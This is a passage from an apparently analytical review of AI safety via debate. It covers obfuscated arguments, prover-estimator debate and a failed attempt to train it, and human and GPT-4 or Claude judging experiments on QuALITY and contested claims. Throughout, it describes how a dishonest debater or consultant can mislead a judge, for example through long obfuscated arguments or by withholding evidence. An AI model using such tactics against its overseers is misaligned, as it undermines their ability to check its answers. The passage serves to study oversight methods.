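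Barnes and Christiano saw a milder version of this in their physics problems. They drew two honest arguments as trees of subquestions, and each tree had about 20 to 30 nodes before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the end of a branch of the first tree, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Honest explanations get this long because an expert relies on concepts and intuitions that the judge does not share, and has to replace them with many small steps.

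In the RSA case, the honest debater could probably just tell the judge that the argument is suspicious, because factoring is a famously hard problem, and Barnes and Christiano do not think that example would defeat debate. They believed, however, that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of their physics questions, and that these looked much like honest ones. An expert may feel that an approach is needlessly messy without being able to justify that to a novice. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest argument, saying that it is long and must contain a mistake somewhere.

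A reader of the post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. So the claim that the mistakes are hard to find depends on the judgment of a small group that had been working on the same problems for months. The mathematical point does not depend on that judgment. If nobody can tell which branch contains the mistake, the overseer has to check a large share of the steps, and if there is enough time for that, both sides could write out their full arguments for a checker without a debate.

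### Estimates in place of rebuttals

Doubly-efficient debate, described earlier, avoids obfuscation, but the debaters have to write out the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that debaters could still narrow the dispute to one claim. The honest opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, instead of finding the mistake.

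Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The protocol works out what Bob's new estimates imply about the larger claim. If they differ from his earlier estimate, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one.
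4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice's claim is false and rests on four subclaims, of which one is false, but neither of them knows which. Bob says that each has a 75% chance of being true and that one of them is certainly false. This fits his earlier estimate that the main claim is almost certainly false, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit. She picks a subclaim, says that 75% is too low, and a person checks it. Three times in four she gains 0.25, and one time in four she loses 0.75:

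0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average. She can profit only if she can tell the false subclaim from the true ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her gains from lying small and takes only moderately more computation than hers. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to use few subclaims per round. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody would have in training. A training method would need another way to find the estimator.

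An honest Alice also needs to know the answers to her own subclaims and to have a stable argument, meaning one in which small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim gives the conclusion a probability of at most ρε of changing.

Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Removing the majority would require overturning 100 of the 400. If those 100 are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, while the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ = 4. In a proof that needs every step, a single mistake is enough to make it fail. If a true claim depends on both of its halves, ρ = 2, and ten rounds of halving compound this to 2¹⁰. Training would then need about a thousand debates to give a useful signal, which is no better than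 guessing where the mistake is. The protocol therefore helps most when a conclusion rests on a lot of overlapping evidence, and helps little with long chains of reasoning.

An early version defined the stability condition with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined the project found and repaired the error, and the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

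Without stability, an honest Bob can still stop a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice may also lose. When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Her doubt seems right for unstable arguments. An overseer can always avoid being fooled by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, but the 2020 problem was how to avoid being fooled while still accepting honest arguments with the same structure.

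The protocol also leaves out much of what people usually mean by rebuttal. Bob never explains why Alice is wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the argument and counterargument of the 2018 design. In the proof, its many rounds serve to catch inconsistent estimates, which is a different benefit from letting a judge hear the other side's answer.

### An attempt to train the protocol

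Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, trained language models to act as prover and estimator on questions from QuALITY. Both started as Llama 3.2, a small model with 1 billion parameters. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and checked the final subclaims by majority vote.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. After every iteration, the estimator was trained to reduce its Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. A true claim given 100% scores 0, and any claim given 50% scores 0.25. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth iteration. This schedule follows the theory, in which the estimator adapts to a prover whose strategy stays fixed for a while.

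Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, with estimators that were still erratic and provers that earned rewards near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

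A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could see the whole passage. Under these conditions, a difference between two estimates is weak evidence of whether the original answer is right. The theory assumes that an honest prover can break a claim into relevant parts and that the estimator can learn sensible probabilities for them, but these models could do neither.

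Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and does not come from the models' size or the implementation, but their evidence is too weak to support this. They themselves list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and a more capable model might well write coherent subclaims. They planned to compare the protocol with ordinary debate and with a model that answers directly, but they report no results for either and no final-answer accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether the protocol is worse than these alternatives. They also kept the debates shallow and did not build any arguments with hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscation, which is its main purpose.

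## Human experiments with one and two turns under a time limit

Unlike the reports on the physics debates, two experiments from 2022 give accuracy figures. In April, Parrish and colleagues published a test of single-turn debate, and in October they published a follow-up that added a round of counter-arguments. Both experiments use stories from QuALITY and let the judge open the story, but without enough time to read all of it.

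Bowman led the New York University group that ran both experiments, and he explained their design in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022). The group wanted reading time to stand in for expertise, so the writers spend about 20 minutes reading a story and the judge spends less. People wrote the arguments because the language models of the time handled long texts badly, and because skilled writers would better show whether the approach could work.

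### Ninety seconds with the story

For the April study, Parrish and colleagues picked 14 freelance writers from 112 applicants. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one, in at most 500 characters, and each added one to three quotations of up to 250 characters from the story. The experimenters did not tell the writers which answer was correct. For each judge who chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend.

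One question asks how Si, a retired space pilot, showed humility. The correct answer is that he didn't expect anyone in a fancy bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a genuine line in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and concluded that he does not care about prestige. An opponent could have objected that wanting a more useful present is practical rather than humble, but the writers worked independently, so nobody did.

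The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Then they started a 90-second clock and saw the story alone, with both sides' quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story. Three workers judged each question in each of these three conditions, and no worker saw the same question in more than one condition.

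About one task in ten was an attention check. In the conditions with quotations or arguments, the experimenters made these checks by attaching material from a different question to the wrong answer. The median worker got 88.9% of the checks right, so most workers were trying.

Parrish and colleagues break accuracy down by how they selected the wrong answers. Some had attracted QuALITY's hurried readers, some had seemed the most tempting to readers who knew the whole story, and about half met both criteria.

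| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half the questions are in the top row, so overall accuracy must have been between 65% and 69% with the story only, about 73% with quotations added, and 70% or 71% with both quotations and arguments. Adding the quotations raised accuracy by roughly five to eight percentage points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by two or three.

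The loss may be due to chance. The published data contain 1,472 questions, each judged by three workers, which makes about 4,400 judgments per condition. If these judgments were independent, chance could produce a difference of about two points. The true margin is probably wider, because workers shared questions and each worker judged many of them. Still, a five-point gain from the arguments would probably have shown up in this much data.

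The condition with quotations but no arguments still includes an element of debate, because two opposed writers chose the quotations, each looking for the lines that best supported one side. If quotations and arguments together count as single-turn debate, then debate beat the story alone by two to four points. The finding that debate does not help therefore applies to the written arguments, once the judge has the evidence that both advocates selected. The pixel experiment of 2018 left open a similar possibility, that opposed advocates help mainly by finding good evidence.

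### How the workers used the arguments

Workers took a median of 69 seconds to answer with only the story, 54 seconds when quotations were added, and 57 seconds with both quotations and arguments. Two arguments of the maximum length total about 170 words, which would take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Adding the arguments raised the median time by only three seconds, so the workers must have skimmed them or read them instead of parts of the story.

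Of the 91 workers who completed a survey afterwards, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them, either from the start or after some had misled them. The other 19 fitted neither group. Workers who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Parrish and colleagues thought the mistrust was logical but had not intended workers to ignore the arguments altogether.

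The arguments did affect verdicts, though. For every ten extra words in an argument, workers became 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer. Each additional quotation raised that likelihood by 4.2 points when arguments accompanied the quotations and by 2.8 points when they did not. Arguments for correct and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so length was a poor guide to the truth, and some workers were responding to features that either side could supply. Accuracy rose by about four points between a worker's first and last tasks, but the gain was similar in every condition, so practice did not help workers with arguments in particular.

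Parrish and colleagues had found little evidence that 90 seconds was too short when they tried different limits with a separate group of 55 workers. They began with 60 seconds, and several workers complained that they could not read the arguments in that time. The experimenters then gave 90 seconds for half of the questions in the second round, and compared 90 with 120 seconds in the third. The longer limits made almost no difference to accuracy, and workers were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. Where a longer limit did help, it mostly helped workers who had only the story.

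These pilots and the early finishes show that the time limit rarely stopped anyone. They are weaker evidence that careful reading would not have helped, because the payment rewarded speed and gave workers a reason not to use extra time when the limit was raised. A worker received 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for a correct answer. Someone who was right 65% of the time therefore earned 41 cents per task on average, or $24.60 an hour at one minute per task. A worker who took 90 seconds per task and got every answer right would have earned only $22 an hour.

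### A second round and more time

Parrish and colleagues suggested that some workers may have been misled because the arguments were independent of each other, and that debate might need counter-arguments that point out the flaws in the other side's case. In a comment on Bowman's post, Christiano wrote that he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle these questions, though he thought they might have to become quite complicated. If they could not, he would change his views about debate or human reasoning fairly significantly.

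For the October study, Parrish and colleagues kept the April arguments and hired ten new writers (twelve, according to an appendix) to rebut them. A writer saw both opening arguments with their quotations and wrote a counter-argument to one of them, adding new quotations if they helped. Writers were instructed to respond to the assigned argument, not simply to make a better case for the other answer. No writer saw the opposing counter-argument, so the result was a two-round debate with simultaneous turns, except that different people wrote the two rounds.

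One question is about what mainly concerns an alien ship that has trapped some passengers. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. In the opening for the wrong answer, the writer argues that the ship's masters want the captives undamaged, as bounty hunters typically would. In the counter-argument to that opening, the writer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quotes the ship's assurance that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. In the counter-argument to the correct answer, the writer calls that answer's opening deceptive and insists that the masters set a trap and are probably bounty hunters.

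The judges were better placed to answer accurately than the April workers. Parrish and colleagues received 144 applications, hired 32 people, tested them in a pilot and kept the 16 who were most accurate once they could see the story. In the main experiment, each judge had up to five minutes with the story and the first round before giving an answer. The judge then saw the second round and had up to five more minutes to answer again. Each round contained arguments and quotations in one condition, and only quotations in the other.

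Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with three degrees of confidence for each answer and abstention in the middle. Under the "simple" payment scheme, abstaining earned 15 cents and the most confident answer won or lost 60 cents, so it was worthwhile to answer when at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the experimenters had expected, and some disliked appearing indecisive. The experimenters therefore introduced a second scheme, in which abstaining earned 20 cents and the most confident answer won 45 cents or lost 55. Under this scheme, judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

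### What the counter-arguments changed

Each cell below gives the figures for the first and second judgments, separated by an arrow. The last column gives the share of answers that were correct, excluding abstentions.

| Payment scheme | Judge sees | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Correct among answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Story and quotations | 74.8 → 74.8 | 17.1 → 17.5 | 8.0 → 7.7 | 81.4 → 81.0 |
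| Simple | Story, quotations and arguments | 72.8 → 72.2 | 20.4 → 20.7 | 6.8 → 7.1 | 78.1 → 77.7 |
| Abstention encouraged | Story and quotations | 63.3 → 66.7 | 13.7 → 13.7 | 23.0 → 19.6 | 82.2 → 83.0 |
| Abstention encouraged | Story, quotations and arguments | 60.6 → 64.7 | 13.3 → 13.3 | 26.1 → 22.0 | 82.0 → 82.9 |

The bottom row taken alone would suggest that rebuttal helps, since correct answers rise by 4.1 points after the counter-arguments. But judges who never saw an argument improved almost as much, with only new quotations and a second look at the story. To isolate the counter-arguments, the change without arguments has to be subtracted from the change with them:

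Simple scheme: (72.2 − 72.8) − (74.8 − 74.8) = −0.6 points

Abstention encouraged: (64.7 − 60.6) − (66.7 − 63.3) = +0.7 points

The two results are close to zero and have opposite signs. Among the answers given, the net change is even smaller, at most 0.2 points under either scheme.

The share of wrong verdicts did not fall under either payment scheme, although rebuttals are supposed to reduce wrong verdicts in particular by exposing the errors behind them. When the payments encouraged abstention, some abstentions became correct answers after the second look, but the share of wrong answers stayed the same, with or without arguments.

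The subtraction also removes any benefit from quotations that the counter-arguments introduced, so the net change measures only what the counter-arguments add to the quotations. In the story of the alien ship, for example, the best part of the rebuttal is the line about questioning and examining the passengers, which a judge in the condition without arguments would also see. However, new quotations do not seem to have helped much on their own, since the share of correct answers without arguments stayed at 74.8% under the simple scheme.

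Two rounds of argument also did not make judges more accurate than quotations alone. At the second judgment under the simple scheme, judges with arguments were right in 77.7% of the answers they gave, against 81.0% for judges without them. Judges with arguments were also more often confidently wrong. When the payments encouraged abstention, the difference in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when little depends on the answer, but this is a conjecture. Their statistical analysis found no significant effect of arguments on accuracy and no significant interaction with the payment scheme. The judges also worked under the simple scheme first, so they had more practice by the time the payments changed.

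### How large an effect the study could have missed

The results come from very few judges. The experimenters selected 16, but the F(1,12) statistic they report for the payment scheme implies that the analysis included only 13. They report no power analysis, which would estimate how likely the experiment was to detect an effect of a given size.

With 13 judges, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average effect is at least about 0.85 times its standard deviation across judges. As a rough estimate, suppose each judge answered 50 questions with arguments and 50 without, and changed one answer in ten between the first and second judgments. Chance alone would give the judges' net changes a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so the counter-arguments would need to raise accuracy by about five points for the test to detect their effect reliably. With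 100 questions in each condition, they would need to raise it by about four. Real differences between the judges would raise both figures.

There was little room for a gain of this size. Bowman notes that readers without a time limit reach about 90% with four options, so the ceiling with two is probably a little higher. The October judges already got about 78% to 83% of their answers right. The study could reliably detect a benefit from the counter-arguments only if they closed roughly half of the remaining gap. It is therefore evidence against a large benefit from one round of rebuttal in this setting, but it could easily have missed a benefit of two points. A reliable gain of that size might still be useful for training.

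The April study had many more judgments and is better evidence on whether openings help. But its judges never saw rebuttals, so it can't make up for the October study's weak evidence on them.

### The clock and the open story

Time pressure is unlikely to explain the October result. In the pilot, the 16 best judges read the first round without the story and without a time limit. Their median response times were 73 seconds for the first round, another 56 seconds for the second, and 117 seconds for the final answer, with the story open. The experimenters set the five-minute limit by adding the 75th-percentile response times for the first round (101 seconds) and for the story (195 seconds). Michael and colleagues later wrote that judges in both studies had 90 seconds with the story, but that was true only in April.

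In the pilot, careful judges spent 73 seconds on the first round alone, and this figure includes cases in which they saw only the quotations. The April workers spent 57 seconds on the arguments, quotations and story together, so haste may have contributed to the April result even though the time limit did not constrain them. In October, judges had time to read everything except the whole story, and the arguments still didn't help.

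Access to the story is a better explanation. Michael and colleagues, whose team included Bowman and one other researcher from the October study, suggest that judges may have paid little attention to the arguments because they learned more by skimming the story. The survey and the three extra seconds in April fit this suggestion. So does the question about the alien ship, where the opening argument for the correct answer already includes the point that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge could probably check that by quickly searching the text on screen, and would then not need a rebuttal. The choice of judges may have added to the problem in October, because the experimenters kept the people who did best when they had the story open.

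Even so, the judges did not ignore the arguments completely. Argument length influenced the April workers, and under the simple scheme the October judges gave more wrong answers with arguments than without. It seems more likely that the arguments moved some verdicts towards the truth and others away from it, with little overall effect. An experiment that hid the story could distinguish between these explanations. The October pilot hid it for the first two judgments, but the paper reports only response times from that stage. Later studies kept the story hidden throughout.

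Some of the questions may also be poorly suited to debate. Parrish and colleagues reviewed a sample and found that many questions had one clearly right answer and one plainly false one. The writer arguing for the false answer was at a strong disadvantage and sometimes lied or quoted lines out of context. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible even though one was better. On these questions, the writer with the weaker answer may not make any false claims for a rebuttal to expose.

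Barnes had run into a related problem in her own trial debates about a short story. In a comment on Bowman's post, she wrote that debaters often could not say why they thought a passage implied something, because the impression came from style and word choice as well as from quotable lines. The evidence might also consist of many quotations that each counted for little. But she guessed that the April study had failed simply because its debates were too shallow.

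### One counter-argument and no reply

The October study made the debates only slightly deeper, but most counter-arguments responded to the opening they attacked, as the design required. Team members who had read the stories judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly did so. They also rated quality from 1 to 10, based on whether they could think of a more convincing argument for the same side.

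| | For the correct answer | For the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Counter-argument | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The correct side's lead in the ratings grew from 0.3 to 0.8 points in the second round. One would expect this if the truth is easier to defend in a rebuttal, but the change is weak evidence because two raters typically differed by more than a point on the same text. The raters also knew the story, and a judge who has not read it may be unable to tell the better counter-argument from the worse one.

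The second round let each side accuse the other. In the alien-ship example, the honest writer says that the bounty hunters are an invention, and the dishonest writer says that the opposing argument is deceptive. Neither can reply, so the honest writer cannot explain that a trap does not imply bounty hunters, and the dishonest writer does not have to produce a line that mentions them. Formal theory gives little reason to expect a benefit at this point, because the dispute has not yet narrowed to something the judge can check. The judge could narrow it by asking a question, but the October design did not allow that. Bowman had thought that a hurried judge would cope better with several turns, especially if the judge could influence the debate.

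The design also could not test whether the prospect of rebuttal improves the arguments. Advocates who know that an opponent will answer them have a reason to avoid claims that are easy to refute. But the October openings came from the April study, whose writers expected no reply, and the writers of the counter-arguments knew that they would have the last word. Michael and colleagues make a similar point about both studies, and suggest that writers who had to keep defending their claims might have lied less and told the judge more. The net change of −0.6 or +0.7 points therefore measures only the effect of adding counter-arguments to openings that had already been written.

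Bowman called the April result "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. After the October result, he wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not for this task in a "time-limited, discussion-limited setting".

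## Human judges and longer exchanges

In 2023, Michael and colleagues, another team from the New York University group, removed both limits that Bowman had named. Their judges could think for as long as they liked, question the debaters and ask for another round whenever they were unsure. But they saw only the lines of the story that the debaters quoted.

### Debates that the judge could prolong

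Nineteen people both debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. They debated hard questions from QuALITY. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely settle a debate.

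A speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. After each round, the judge commented and gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. The judge then either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at 50% without asking for another round scores −1. One who stops when 99% sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6, so overconfidence is expensive. Continuing is cheap by comparison. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure gains from another round if it raises that figure to 92%.

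| Advocates | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Mean rounds | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human advocates, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges), and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Michael and colleagues also did not assign sessions to the four conditions at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but devised the consultancy baseline only in June, so participants had less practice with consultancy. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael cautioned that the result comes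 from a single domain.

Still, 84% is high for judges who started at 50%. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling at about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable or had the wrong answer marked as correct. The two best judges made no mistakes in 36 debates.

Human debaters revealed less of the story to the judge than human consultants did, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%, so debate's advantage did not come from showing more of the text. Judges in consultancy lacked the evidence that a dishonest consultant preferred to leave out. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in about half of all wrong consultancy verdicts the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, an opponent supplies that evidence without being asked. This explains why debate beats consultancy, but it does not show that rebuttal is needed, because an opponent can supply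 the evidence in an opening statement.

Extra rounds can also achieve very little. Debates between copies of GPT-4, a strong model at the time, lasted longer than the human debates but left judges no more accurate than consultancy did. Judges rated how well the GPT-4 debaters answered each other's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters, and 35% of the text that the GPT-4 debaters quoted repeated earlier quotations.

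### What else had changed since 2022

The experiments behind the 84% and the null results of 2022 differ in almost every respect, so comparing them does not show that the additional rounds improved accuracy.

| | April 2022 | October 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One | Two | As many as the judge wanted |
| Authors of the rebuttals | None | New writers | The debaters who wrote the openings |
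| Order of the rebuttals | None | Simultaneous | Sequential |
| Did the opening's author expect a reply? | No | No | Yes |
| Judge's questions | None | None | After every round |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to five minutes per round | Quotations only |
| Time to read the arguments | Unlimited only before they appeared | Up to five minutes per round | Unlimited |
| Advocates | Freelance writers | The same writers, then new ones | Mostly competitive debaters |
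| Judges | Online workers | Workers selected for accuracy | The debaters themselves, with feedback after each debate |
| Judge's incentive | Bonus for a correct answer | Bonus or loss, depending on confidence | Hourly pay and a leaderboard |
| Debate compared with | Story alone, or with quotations | Story and quotations | Consultancy |

The length limits and the selection of questions also differed. Michael and colleagues credit the judge's chance to ask questions, as well as the hidden story and the need to keep defending claims. Any of these might have been enough to change the result. The last row of the table matters too, because in 2022 debate had to improve on a judge who was already reading the evidence, whereas in 2023 it had to beat an advisor who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The same protocol could therefore fail the 2022 comparison and pass the 2023 one.

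Michael and colleagues include an example transcript that shows how hard it is to separate these changes. In the story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge's probability for the correct answer fell from 50% before the debate to 30% after the openings, so a single-turn debate would have produced the wrong verdict. It then rose to 60% after the second round and 99% after the third.

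The judge had leaned the wrong way after the openings partly because of a misreading. The honest debater had quoted a line about the police finding a cache of arms, but the judge thought she had not mentioned arms at all. She pointed this out in her second speech. The judge also asked whether the "fat little Russian" whom the Cubans accused of framing them was Pashkov, and she quoted a line in which he calls himself short and fat. When the judge asked how the framing worked, she quoted Pashkov leaving an invoice, which he had taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge had asked the dishonest debater for a longer extract from the arms deal, and that debater quoted Pashkov pocketing the same invoice, which helped the honest debater's case.

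In the later rounds, one debater corrected an oversight, answered two questions from the judge and introduced several new quotations. She also rebutted her opponent, noting that the scene he cited came before the arrests and that Pashkov had since betrayed the Cubans. But without the judge's questions, the debate might have gone quite differently.

Pilot experiments by Michael and colleagues also suggest that further rounds help more when the judge can say what they should address. The team first tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Judges had basic confusions that nobody addressed, and debaters repeated points because they could not tell whether they had already won them. Debates often ended too soon because the honest debater overrated her own case. The team gives no figures for these pilots.

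### Verdicts after a single round

The judges in the main experiment were wrong in 16% of the human debates. Michael and colleagues read each of these transcripts and tagged the causes of the mistake, often more than one. Their percentages correspond to 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies.

| Cause of the mistake | Wrong debates (of 24) | Wrong consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advocate left out important evidence | 11 | 5 |
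| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest advocate | 9 | 5 |
| Dishonest advocate played on a false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped too early, after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Debaters did not respond to each other | 5 | 0 |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 2 | 1 |

Eight of the 24 mistakes came from judges who stopped before anyone could answer the argument that had convinced them. This is the study's best hint that rebuttals matter, but it would be stronger evidence if Michael and colleagues had also reported how many correct verdicts came after a single round. If 38 of the 154 debates ended after one round, six mistakes would be an error rate of 16%, the same as in the whole sample. If only 15 did, the error rate would be 40%. Calling these decisions "early" also relies partly on hindsight, since a judge who stopped after the openings and was right had no reason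 to regret it.

Even a full breakdown of accuracy by length would not show whether rebuttals help, because the judges chose the length. They tended to stop once they felt sure, which happened sooner on easy questions. Suppose there are 100 debates, 60 easy and 40 hard. After the openings, judges are right in 57 of the easy debates and stop. In the hard ones they would be right only 24 times, so they continue for two more rounds and end up right 30 times. The rebuttals raise accuracy from 60% to 75% in the hard debates, and from 81% to 87% overall. Yet comparing debates by length could make rebuttals look harmful, because accuracy is 95% in those that stopped after one round and 75% in those that lasted three.

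The bias can also run the other way. An impatient judge may stop early and read carelessly, so short debates would end in more wrong verdicts even if rebuttals did not help. Since both kinds of judge probably exist, the direction of the bias in a raw comparison is unclear. The same problem affects the average lengths in the results table. Human consultancies lasted longer than human debates and had worse verdicts, but judges probably prolonged them because they did not trust the consultant.

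Comparing each judge's probabilities within a debate would help, because the question and the people stay the same. The judges stated a probability after every round, but Michael and colleagues report only the average gain from the start of the debate to its end, divided by the number of rounds. This was 0.09 bits per round in human debates and 0.01 in human consultancies. Reporting the gains from openings and rebuttals separately would be informative, but it would not show what the judges who stopped after the openings would have learned from a rebuttal.

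Because judges stopped too soon, Michael and colleagues suggest making them wait at least one more round after the openings, or after a change of mind. Experimenters could measure how that round affects accuracy by imposing it on a random half of the judges who wanted to stop and comparing them with the other half. The extra round might well help, since judges who claimed to be at least 95% sure in human debates were right only 88% of the time.

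### Judges who already lean towards an answer

Michael and colleagues list among their study's limitations that judges have no existing opinions about the plot of an unfamiliar story. Two later studies chose judges who already leaned towards one side.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people in the United States with either mainstream or sceptical views and asked them to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The advisors were copies of GPT-4o. Judges who heard two opposed advisors were right 70.1% of the time, and debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the subject.

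On the COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 in a test of whether the effect of debate depended on prior belief). Much of it seems to come from the consultancies, in which mainstream judges were somewhat less accurate than sceptics, although that gap was not significant either. In debate, the two groups were about equally accurate.

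Rahman and colleagues also had two language models classify the methods of persuasion. The debaters presented conflicting evidence on about two thirds of the claims, and the consultants on roughly half. The debaters pointed out an inconsistency or a fallacy on only 7% or 8% of the claims. If the classification is reliable, an opponent helped these judges mostly by presenting facts that the other side had left out, which does not require a second round. The experiment compares debate with consultancy, not shorter debates with longer ones, so it cannot confirm this.

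In the largest and most recent of the three studies, Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could carry over lessons from an earlier one. Every debate had three rounds of simultaneous speeches of at most 100 words each, which removes the problem of judges choosing the length.

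The questions concern ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, including supersonic air travel. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s was limited to exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. They required the debater with the false statement to argue throughout from the false general belief, which kept it from adopting a harmless reading of its claim. The debates used no hidden text or verified quotations, so judges had only the arguments and their own sense of what was plausible.

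| What the judges did | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Heard a consultant | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Read a debate and judged alone | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 |

The main result is a gain of 16.3 points among people who judged alone (p = .028), while consultancy brought no improvement. Some of that gain is probably luck. These judges began at 41%, well below the other groups, although recruitment should have put every group near 50%. Some of them were presumably guessing, and people who guess wrong once have an even chance of guessing right the next time, regardless of what they read in between.

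People in the two discussion experiments also read a debate and gave a verdict before they talked to anyone. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The decimals in the published percentages are consistent with groups of 92, 127 and 105 judges. Pooling these groups gives a rise from about 48% to 59%, so ten points seems a better estimate of the debates' effect than sixteen. The comparison with consultancy is also less firm than the separate tests suggest, because final accuracy differs by nine points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of this size.

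Carro and colleagues used the related question to test whether correcting one belief would also correct others connected to it. A judge who had read the debate about American policy, for example, might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, which they take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the confidence interval, 49% to 67%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

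### Three rounds and the gain from rebuttal

None of these three studies assigned the number of rounds at random. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide, Carro and colleagues always used three rounds, and Rahman and colleagues compared different protocols. The studies are good evidence that people can learn from a debate that includes replies, but they don't show that the replies themselves help.

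The gain from a three-round debate is a sum:

total gain = gain from the openings + further gain from rounds two and three.

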